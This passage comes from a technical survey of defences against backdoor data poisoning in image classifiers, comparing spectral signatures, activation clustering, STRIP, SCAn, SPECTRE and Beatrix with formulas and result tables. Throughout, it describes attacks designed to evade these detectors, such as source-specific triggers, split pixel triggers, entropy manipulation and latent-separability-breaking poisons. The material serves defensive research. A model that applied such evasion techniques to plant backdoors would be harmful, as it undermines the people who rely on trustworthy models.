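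In the final case, the clean points are back in their original places, and there are eight poisoned images instead of two. The average moves to (2.5, 0), halfway between the groups. Every poisoned image now scores 6.25, and the clean ones score 2.25, 6.25 or 12.25. The direction v is still correct, but the score no longer distinguishes the groups, because it measures distance from the average and both groups are equally far from it.

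### What the defender has to assume

The stretched class shows that the gap must be large compared with the class's natural variation. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer raised this issue by asking what would happen if a class such as "mammals" contained bears, dogs and cats. The published paper includes a test on a merged class of cats and dogs, poisoned with cars, in which the filter removed every poisoned sample. The reviewer remained unconvinced, partly because nobody had tested strongly separated subgroups or harmless outliers.

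Later work found cases where the gap was too small. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter fails when there are between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, because the clean images vary more in some other direction. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the experimenters specified which class to search.

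Both methods also assume that poison is a minority of its class, but an attacker who poisons a small share of the whole dataset can still fill much of one class. If the target class originally made up a fraction q of the data and the attacker relabels a fraction p of the data into it, the poisoned share of that class becomes p/(q + p). In a balanced ten-class dataset, poisoning 10% of the data this way makes half of the target class poison. Guo and colleagues found that once the share passes one half, activation clustering with the size test flags the clean samples and keeps the poison.

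The defender also needs an upper bound on the share of poisoned samples. The spectral filter takes this bound as an input, and the size test compares cluster sizes with it. Setting the bound high to be safe means flagging more clean samples. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share to 33% by default and multiplies it by 1.5, so its default settings flag about half of every class.

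### Combining the two methods in 2026

Researchers have mostly used these methods as separate baselines. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) combines them into one score and tests it on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two labels.

K-means always divides a class in two, so Tamang flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Spectral scores have different scales in different classes, so Tamang converts each one into a rank between 0 and 1 within its class. The fused score is the average of this rank and the clustering flag, which is 1 or 0.

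The study includes five unpoisoned control runs on each dataset. On PneumoniaMNIST, clustering flagged none of the 4,708 clean images in any run. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none of the 50,000 clean images in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. Only the random seed differed between the runs, and Tamang has no firm explanation for the results. The counts would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting roughly 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other, just inside the guard. Two of the ten clean classes in Chen and colleagues' table split 30/70 and would also have triggered a flag.

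Tamang poisoned the data by pasting a bright 3 × 3 square into the corner of images from other classes and relabelling them as the target class. The results below are averages over five runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula above gives the poisoned share of the target class.

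| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Clustering recall | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

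Clustering worked on PneumoniaMNIST even when only 4% of the class was poisoned, a level at which Guo and colleagues had found it nearly useless on MNIST. This is probably because the poisoned activations were farther from the clean ones on PneumoniaMNIST, and clustering can separate even a small group if it is far enough from the rest.

The fused score beats the spectral score in every row but the last, but this is weaker evidence against the spectral method than it seems. Ranking within classes gives the most extreme image in a clean class the same score as the most extreme one in the poisoned class. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned image in the target class above every clean one would therefore reach an AUROC of only about 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 on the three PneumoniaMNIST rows. The measured values are almost identical to these limits, so the spectral method ordered the target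 class nearly perfectly, and converting its scores to ranks lost most of the benefit.

The ranks also limit a stricter rule that Tamang tested, which flags a sample only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class. In one PneumoniaMNIST run with 5% poisoning, clustering alone caught all 235 poisons with no false alarms, while the stricter rule caught 145. The target class had 1,449 images, so the rule could flag at most 145.

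Both methods failed in the last row of the table, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs. Tamang attributes this to the guard, which would suppress the flag if k-means had divided a half-poisoned class roughly in half. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures scored only 0.545. The likely cause is the same as in the small example with eight poisons, where the average falls midway between the two groups and both get the same scores. The conversion to ranks cannot explain the low result, because a perfect ordering of the target class would still have given about 0.78.

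Raising the guard would not solve this, because it would have to reach about 50% to flag a half-poisoned class and would then also flag all ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues measured.

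## STRIP (2019): measuring how stable a prediction is when images are blended

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", examines each input on its own and uses only the network's output probabilities, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures compare samples with one another and need the network's activations. STRIP blends the input with many unrelated images and checks how certain the network remains. Blending should make the network uncertain when its prediction depends on the ordinary content of the image, but not when the prediction depends on a trigger. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP as a run-time check, but later researchers also applied it to training sets.

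### Blending a digit

The paper's main example uses the MNIST digits. Gao and colleagues put a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and labelled all 600 as 7. The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7.

They then blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's prediction changed from blend to blend. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time. They also made 1,000 blends each of a 7, a 0 and a 3. With the square, the prediction was always 7. Without it, the predictions varied even for the real 7, so an image doesn't look suspicious just because it belongs to the target class.

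### From entropy to a threshold

STRIP turns this stability into a number using entropy. If yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, and there are M classes, the entropy of the nth blend is

Hₙ = − Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, summed over i = 1 to M

The score of the input is the average over all N blends:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

Suppose a network with ten classes gives one of them a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine. The large probability contributes 0.014 bits of entropy and the nine small ones together contribute 0.098, for a total of about 0.11 bits. If the network instead gives four classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33 bits, for a total of about 1.85. An input is suspicious if most of its blends produce low-entropy predictions like the first.

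This score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, which is not quite the same as whether its predictions agree. Because STRIP computes the entropy of each blend separately, a network that was 99% sure of a 5, then a 3, then a 0, then a 7 would also score 0.11 bits. Averaging the four sets of probabilities before taking the entropy would give about 2.06 bits. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the network unsure about clean images, not just inconsistent.

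To set the threshold, the defender chooses an acceptable false rejection rate (false positive rate). The defender then computes H for a set of clean images and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threshold is the matching percentile:

threshold = μ − zσ, where z is 2.05 for a rate of 2%, 2.33 for 1% and 2.58 for 0.5%

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the entropy of clean inputs had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false rejection rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.27. STRIP flags any input with lower entropy. Setting the threshold this way requires no triggered examples.

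The normal curve is only an approximation, since entropy cannot be negative. On MNIST with the square trigger, a false rejection rate of 0.05% gave a threshold below zero, which no input could reach. The follow-up paper *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) drops the curve and ranks the clean scores instead. With 2,000 clean inputs, setting the threshold at the 20th lowest score gives a false rejection rate of 1%.

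### Results on small and large triggers

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each experiment, with 100 blends per image. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold at 1% false rejection | Triggered images missed (false acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
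| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

At a false rejection rate of 1%, the paper reports an average false acceptance rate of 0.46%. The rate was not below 1% for the square trigger on MNIST, although the paper states that it always was. Clean digits had low entropy even after blending, which put the threshold close to zero and left little room below it for triggered digits. The gap between clean and triggered images was much wider on CIFAR-10. With the small trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest entropy of any triggered image was below 0.00000001.

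STRIP also detected a trigger that covers the entire picture. The researchers blended a Hello Kitty cartoon over CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and the backdoor worked on 99.98% of them. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two would separate them without error. When the trigger was a small patch at 90% transparency, which is almost invisible, STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

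Weaker backdoors were harder for STRIP to catch. In a follow-up, Gao and colleagues tested it on a traffic-sign network released by another group, in which the trigger worked 97.44% of the time. At a false rejection rate of 3%, STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images. They see a less reliable backdoor as the tradeoff an attacker accepts to evade detection, much as Chou and colleagues argued for SentiNet.

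### What changes compared with SentiNet

SentiNet and STRIP both test whether a prediction stays the same when the context changes. In SentiNet, Chou and colleagues cut out a suspicious region and paste it onto other images. STRIP blends the whole input with other images, so it doesn't have to find the trigger. It needs no heatmap, segmentation or access to the network's gradients, and it is fast. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered images and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

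Gao and colleagues argue that STRIP handles large triggers better than SentiNet, which would have to cut out most of the image. The argument is reasonable, but they did not run SentiNet themselves. They compare STRIP's average false acceptance rate of 0.46% with 5.74% for SentiNet, and acknowledge that the two figures come from different datasets.

Unlike pasting, blending weakens the trigger along with everything else in the image. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) points out that blending can destroy a faint trigger, and STRIP then accepts the input as clean. In that paper's tests, STRIP caught 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, but 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

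Both methods need clean images, but STRIP has looser requirements for them. The follow-up by Gao and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 inputs with traffic signs, and traffic signs with CIFAR-10 images, and still detected every triggered image. Any public collection of images can therefore serve as the backgrounds. The threshold, however, depends on how the particular network responds to clean inputs from its own task.

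### Text and sound

Two sentences cannot be superimposed, so in the follow-up Gao and colleagues replaced 70% of the words in each text input with prominent words from other texts. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, this missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a false rejection rate of 3%. With only two classes, about half of the replacement words come from reviews with the same label as the prediction and tend to support it. When they drew the words only from reviews of the opposite class, the miss rate fell to 2.05%.

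Sound recordings can be mixed much like images. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to speech recognition by perturbing the audio signal, and it still estimates the threshold from benign samples. *STEP* (2026) retested STRIP on a network that recognises speakers. STRIP reached an AUROC of 99.97% for an added tone and 100% for an added natural sound, but only about 76% for two attacks, EmoBack and TrojanRoom, whose triggers change the speech itself. Mixing in another recording can destroy such a trigger, whereas the network can still detect an added tone.

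### STRIP as a training-set filter

When used as a filter, STRIP scores every training sample. With 100 blends per image, CIFAR-10 requires five million predictions, which take far less computation than training the network.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested STRIP in this role with a false positive rate of about 10%. Their defender had 2,000 clean reference images. They chose low poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked, then retrained the network on the filtered data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

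| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples caught | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Image blended over the picture | 0.3% | 14.0% | 93.5% | 88.5% |
| WaNet (slight warp of the picture) | 5% | 4.3% | 93.9% | 81.8% |

The clean-label result is the most encouraging. Activation clustering caught none of these samples and SentiNet caught 2%. STRIP does not depend on a mismatch between the picture and its label. If a blend hides the bird but the network still confidently predicts "bird", the trigger is probably responsible.

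STRIP detected the blended image much less reliably in this retest than it had detected the Hello Kitty trigger in the original paper. *PSBD* (2024), which introduced the detector of the same name, reports a much better result from another retest: STRIP caught 99.3% of samples with a blended Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 11.8%. The poisoning rate was 10%, so the network was trained on 5,000 poisoned pictures, compared with 150 in the earlier retest. It probably learned the trigger more firmly as a result, though the two studies also trained their networks differently. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, STRIP caught only 24.9% of the blended samples even at 10% poisoning. Its advantage on large triggers therefore seems to depend on the network having learned them very well.

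STRIP failed against WaNet in both studies, with a recall of 5.0% on CIFAR-10 in the *PSBD* tests. Its average recall across seven attacks in those tests was 68.9% on CIFAR-10, 61.4% on GTSRB and 53.8% on Tiny ImageNet, each with a false positive rate of around 10%.

When poison is rare, that false positive rate means that most of the deleted pictures are clean. In the BadNets experiment by Qi and colleagues, the filter deleted all 150 poisoned pictures along with about 5,000 clean ones, a precision of 3%. It also deleted about 10% of an unpoisoned dataset, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. A defender may accept that loss to remove a backdoor.

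### Filtering without clean images

As with SentiNet, a defender with no clean data could draw the backgrounds from the suspect dataset, but setting the threshold from it is riskier. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the clean scores have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned and every poisoned sample scores zero, a normal curve fitted to all the scores has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The threshold for a 1% false rejection rate falls from 0.27 to 0.23, and the filter still catches all the poison. At 10% poisoning, the mean falls to 0.87 and the standard deviation rises to 0.41, so the threshold drops below zero and the filter catches nothing. The poisoned scores are still perfectly separated from the clean ones, but there are now enough of them to distort the fitted curve. Deleting the lowest-ranked 1% of samples instead doesn't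 help much, because it removes at most a tenth of the poison at this level.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) sets the threshold differently. It trains a network for one pass over the whole dataset, then filters out samples whose predictions have low entropy. A high threshold would discard many clean samples, so the method starts with a low one and continues training, which should bring the entropy of the remaining poisoned samples below it. The entropy of clean samples falls too, so the defender has to stop before the set of trusted samples becomes too small.

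### Backdoors that do not produce low entropy

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on nearly any image. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) explains that a trigger that works only on certain source classes depends partly on the image's original content, which blending disrupts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. When Qi and colleagues tested STRIP as a filter, it caught 50.7% of the poisoned samples from one such attack.

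An attacker could also target the entropy score directly. Gao and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained so that clean and triggered inputs would have similar entropy after blending. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, close to that of an ordinary network. The two entropy distributions overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

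The researchers reply that a defender could detect the manipulation using clean images alone. Clean images now always scored above 3.0 bits, whereas their mean for the same trigger without the manipulation was 1.11. The highest possible score with ten classes is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the network was close to guessing on every blend. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and the researchers saw the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB.

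This is useful to someone deciding whether to use a purchased model, who can reject it. It is less useful for filtering, because it shows that something is wrong with the dataset without identifying the samples to delete. The defender also needs some idea of normal entropy, and the mean for clean inputs in the original experiments ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 depending on the dataset and network. Gao and colleagues tested only one form of manipulation, so it is unclear whether an attacker could make the distributions overlap while keeping the clean scores within that range.

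## Source-specific triggers and the turn to robust statistics (2019–2023)

SentiNet and STRIP work only if the trigger overrides the rest of the image. Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on having enough poisoned samples, sufficiently different from the clean ones, to shape the statistics of their class. An attacker who controls only some of the training data can avoid both conditions. A source-specific trigger, which acts only on images from certain classes, does not override the rest of the image, and about a hundred poisoned samples can plant a backdoor without changing the direction in which their class varies most.

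### Triggers that act only on chosen classes

Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Demon in the Variant*, first measured how far an ordinary trigger generalises. They pasted a small box on 200 traffic signs from a single GTSRB class and gave them the target label. The trained network then gave the target label to 54.6% of pictures with the box from all classes, and to 98.7% of random images with the box that belonged to no class. The network had evidently learned the trigger as a separate cue for the target label, which is why such triggers still work after cutting, pasting and blending.

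Their targeted contamination attack, TaCT, closes that route by adding cover samples, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To fit them, the network has to learn to predict the target class only when the trigger appears on a picture from the source class. When attack pictures made up 2% of the training set and cover pictures 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of pictures from the source class and 12.1% of the others. Raising the cover share to 1% cut the rate for other classes to 4.7%. A face-recognition system with such a backdoor could mistake one corrupt administrator for the chief executive, yet recognise everyone else correctly even when they wear the same trigger.

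The table gives the false positive rates that Tang and colleagues measured with each detector set to catch 95% of the positives. They scored activation clustering by class, so its false positives are clean classes reported as poisoned. The false positives for the other two detectors are clean images.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
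|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

SentiNet failed even though Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger region. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, probably because a random background image comes from the source class one time in ten on CIFAR-10 but only about one time in 43 on GTSRB. STRIP's false positive rate on GTSRB was still 54.2% when they blended inputs only with images from the source class, which a real defender could not identify. Activation clustering failed because the poisoned activations now overlapped the clean ones. Tang and colleagues expected spectral signatures to fail for the same reason but published no figures.

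### Too little poison to shape the variance

Spectral signatures fail at low poisoning rates even when the trigger works on any image, because poisoned samples add less variance when they make up a smaller share of the class. When that share falls from 10% to 2.5%, the added variance drops by almost three quarters, and Tran and colleagues' proven guarantee would require a gap of about 15 standard deviations between the clean and poisoned means.

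Hayase and colleagues tested this by adding 125 truck pictures with one altered pixel to the 5,000 deer pictures in CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked on 62.7% of triggered pictures, and the spectral filter removed none of the 125. They also used a method from earlier work that weakens the signal without reducing the amount of poison. The attacker splits the poisoned pictures into two or three groups and gives each group a different pixel, which spreads the poison over several directions. At test time the attacker applies all the pixels at once, so the trigger remains just as strong.

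### SCAn: one group or two?

Tang and colleagues' answer to TaCT was the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn. Activation clustering looks at each class in isolation, whereas SCAn uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It treats the activation vector r of a picture in class t as the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + e

The identity μₜ is the same for every picture in the class. The variation e covers pose, lighting, expression and the like, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same normal distribution, with covariance S, in every class. A smile changes one person's face in much the same way as another's, so the defender can use pictures of everyone to estimate its effect. A poisoned class has two identities, μ₁ for the clean pictures and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same kind of variation around each.

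The defender first estimates S from a set of clean pictures. For each class in the suspect data, SCAn then assigns the pictures to two groups at random, estimates the two identities, and reassigns each picture according to which side of a boundary it falls on. The boundary is perpendicular to S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates the groups given the natural variation. SCAn repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the two-group model with a single group centred on μ:

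J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ) ]

The sum is over all pictures in the class, and μⱼ is the identity of the picture's group. J is large when two centres fit the class much better than one.

Two centres fit any class somewhat better than one, which is the forced-split problem that k-means had. SCAn handles this by comparing classes. It standardises the values of J, measures how far each lies from the median in units of the typical deviation, and reports a class as poisoned if this distance exceeds e², about 7.4.

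A derivation by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, reduces the test to a simple form. With n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned pictures out of N in the class,

J = (n₁n₂/N)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀS⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

This is the same quantity that k-means gains by isolating the poison, except that SCAn measures the gap relative to natural variation, so a gap counts for much more along a direction in which clean pictures hardly vary. SCAn is weaker when poison is scarce, because J is then roughly proportional to the number of poisoned pictures. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more at run time.

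Against TaCT, at 95% recall, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. For individual images, the false positive rates were 0.32% and 0.47%, respectively. SCAn's assumption of shared variation seems reasonable for faces and traffic signs, but is harder to defend for broad categories. In a face dataset, people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

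### SPECTRE: whitening the class

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to recover the signal that spectral signatures lose at low poisoning rates. Its main step, whitening, rescales the activations so that clean samples have a variance of one in every direction. A shift that was small compared with the widest natural variation can then become the largest feature of the data.

The stretched class from the earlier spectral signatures example shows how this works. It had two clean images at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −6), and two poisoned images at (5, 0). The spectral filter scored the images along the vertical axis, so the poisoned ones got 0. Suppose the defender knows the statistics of the clean images alone. Their mean is (0, 0), and their variance is 0.5 horizontally and 18 vertically. Whitening divides the horizontal coordinates by √0.5 and the vertical ones by √18. The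 clean images are then all 1.41 from the centre, while the poisoned ones are at (7.07, 0). The squared distances are 2 for the clean images and 50 for the poisoned ones, and the direction of greatest variance is now horizontal.

The defender does not know which images are clean, though, and whitening with the statistics of all ten would shrink the gap it is meant to expose, because the poison raises the horizontal variance to 4.4. The poisoned images would have a squared distance of 3.6, barely more than the 2.7 of the clean images at the top and bottom. No direction would stand out either, because whitening data with its own covariance makes the variance equal in all directions.

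SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which repeatedly discard points that are too extreme for a normal distribution and recompute the mean and covariance from the rest. These estimators need far more samples in higher dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the 4,096-dimensional activations onto a smaller number of leading directions. It tries many values for that number and keeps the one that makes the removed samples look most abnormal.

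The last step is a score. Write h̃ for a whitened activation vector and Σ̃ for the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the class. The quantum entropy score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

The name comes from a regularisation term in the optimisation problem that Q solves. At α = 0, the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by the number of dimensions, so all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In the small example, this puts 98% of the weight on the horizontal axis, and the poisoned images score 49 while the clean ones score at most 2. An intermediate α is useful because poison may occupy one direction or several. With 500 single-pixel poisons, using only the top direction left 118 in the data, while α = 4 left none. With 62 poisons divided among three pixels,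 equal weighting left 22 and α = 4 left five.

The next table compares SPECTRE with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10. Attack success is measured with all pixels present.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
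| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |

With 125 single-pixel poisons, the spectral filter deleted only clean images, and the backdoor became stronger. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to those deletions. But in the last row, the filter also removed no poisons and attack success fell by a similar amount, so much of the difference may be variation between training runs.

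Robust estimation accounts for a large part of SPECTRE's gain. In a test with 250 poisoned samples and a trigger made of two wave patterns, SPECTRE removed 10 of them without whitening, 115 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 248 when it used the robust covariance. The method also worked on clean-label poison. In one such attack, 62 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 85.6%, and SPECTRE found all 62 while spectral signatures found none.

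Other pairs of classes were harder. With dog and cat as the two classes and three trigger pixels, SPECTRE removed only one of the 125 poisoned pictures, and the backdoor survived. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned pictures at an earlier layer, in which case no rescaling of later activations could separate them. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reported similarly uneven results for triggers hidden in distilled data, small synthetic sets that stand in for a full training set. SPECTRE detected the poison on SVHN, a set of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of object pictures. SCAn failed to identify the target class effectively.

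The theory behind the robust estimator doesn't explain SPECTRE's success at these sample sizes. The theory assumes normally distributed clean data and on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share of the class. For 50 dimensions and 2.5% poison, that means about four million samples, ignoring constants, but a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave what it calls the first theoretical justification for the approach, in a simplified setting where many clients train a shared model.

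### Beatrix: which features occur together

SCAn and SPECTRE both look for a difference between two averages. Ma and colleagues argue that this difference shrinks when every poisoned picture has its own trigger. In the attack they studied most closely, a generator network produces a trigger for each picture, and that trigger has little effect on other pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 88.6% of pictures carrying a trigger made for a different picture. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, so this attack requires more control than someone who only contributes data would have.

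Their detector, Beatrix, measures how features combine. Flattening each of a layer's n feature maps into a row of m numbers gives a matrix v, and the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

Entry Gᵢⱼ is large when the visual patterns that maps i and j record are strong in the same places. Suppose the patterns for maps 1 and 2 each appear once in a picture, with strength 1. G₁₂ is 1 if they appear in the same place and 0 otherwise. Each pattern's average strength is the same in both cases, so a method that compared only averages would miss the difference.

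Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which give more weight to strong activations:

Gᵖ = ( vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ )^(1/p)

The powers apply to each entry separately. Ma and colleagues mostly used orders 1 to 4 and joined the distinct entries of all four matrices into one vector.

To judge a picture, Beatrix compares each entry with the same entry's values in clean pictures of the predicted class. It takes the median of those values and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. Values within 10 MADs of the median count as normal. Above that range, the deviation is (value − upper limit) / upper limit, and a matching rule applies below it. If the clean median is 50 and the MAD is 1, the normal range is 40 to 60, and a value of 90 has a deviation of 0.5. The picture's score is the average deviation over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold at a percentile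 of the clean scores, such as the 95th. Medians are useful because a few odd pictures in a small clean set barely move them. When the researchers used means and variances instead, F1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2% to 86.0%.

These are their F1 scores for single images:

| Detector | GTSRB, shared trigger | GTSRB, per-image triggers | CIFAR-10, shared trigger | CIFAR-10, per-image triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
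| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| SCAn | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Half of the test images carried a trigger, so the results overstate how well every method would filter training data. On CIFAR-10 with per-image triggers, Beatrix had a recall of 99.0% and a precision of 95.4%, which implies a false positive rate of about 4.8%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 17% in a training set with 1% poison. Beatrix also tests whole classes by comparing their flagged and unflagged images without assuming a normal distribution, which could prevent these false alarms in clean classes.

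Ma and colleagues also tested Beatrix against an attacker who controls training and penalises differences between the Gram matrices of clean and poisoned images. A heavy penalty cut Beatrix's recall on CIFAR-10 to 14.0% at a 1% false positive rate, but it also reduced the network's accuracy to 69.5%, which a user would notice. A moderate penalty is more worrying because it cut recall to 51.7% while leaving accuracy at 89.8%, and the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time.

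### The price in clean images and prior knowledge

Activation clustering and spectral signatures had removed the need for clean images, but SCAn and Beatrix required them again. Tang and colleagues gave SCAn clean images equal to 10% of the dataset in their main experiments, although 0.3% was enough against a single trigger. SCAn needed 18% when 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes were targets. Beatrix used 30 clean images per class and could still identify the poisoned class with eight. Collecting 30 per class is manageable for ten classes, but a thousand classes would require 30,000 images verified as clean. Both methods tolerate some contamination of the clean set, up to about 17% per class for SCAn and 16% for Beatrix.

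SPECTRE needs no clean images, but it does need an estimate of how many samples are poisoned. It uses this estimate in its robust statistics and, like spectral signatures, deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples. If a defender expects 125 poisoned images when there are 500, SPECTRE will remove at most 188 of them, and the remaining 312 or more are more than enough for a working backdoor. Expecting 500 when there are 125 leads it to delete 750 images, at least 625 of them clean. SPECTRE can find the target class by itself, and did so in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. But it picks whichever class looks most abnormal, so it will delete samples from a class even when nothing is poisoned.

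This extra information makes the methods' scores hard to compare. Yang and colleagues retested all three against TaCT on CIFAR-10 in 2026. SPECTRE, given the target class and the number of poisoned samples, caught 91.8% of those samples. Beatrix caught 46.5% using 30 clean images per class, and SCAn, given the same images, did not find the poisoned class.

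## Do poisoned samples have to look different inside the model? (2021–2024)

SCAn and SPECTRE use better statistics than activation clustering and spectral signatures, but all four methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples of one class form distinct groups in the model's activations. Better statistics may not help if an attacker can plant a working backdoor without creating such groups.

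### Attacks that remove the separation

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) began *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* by checking whether known attacks fit the assumption. In their CIFAR-10 networks, poisoned and clean samples separated visibly under all six attacks they tried, including TaCT and two attacks that give every image its own trigger. The researchers suggest that the network learns a very strong signal for the trigger, because that signal must outweigh everything else in the picture, and that it learns the trigger as a shortcut largely unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary images.

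They then designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, to remove this property. Adap-Blend's trigger is a picture blended over the whole image, and Adap-Patch's is a set of small patches. Both attacks push the network to weigh the trigger together with the image's ordinary content, which mixes the activations of poisoned samples with those of clean ones. The attacker only needs to contribute data, whereas earlier attacks with this aim required control of training.

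In the main experiment, 150 poisoned samples carried the target label, making up 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Qi and colleagues trained a network on the data, ran the four detectors and retrained on the remaining samples. They averaged the results over three runs. Because data augmentation can affect a detector's results, they tried each detector with and without augmentation and reported the better result.

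| Detector | Poison removed, six older attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

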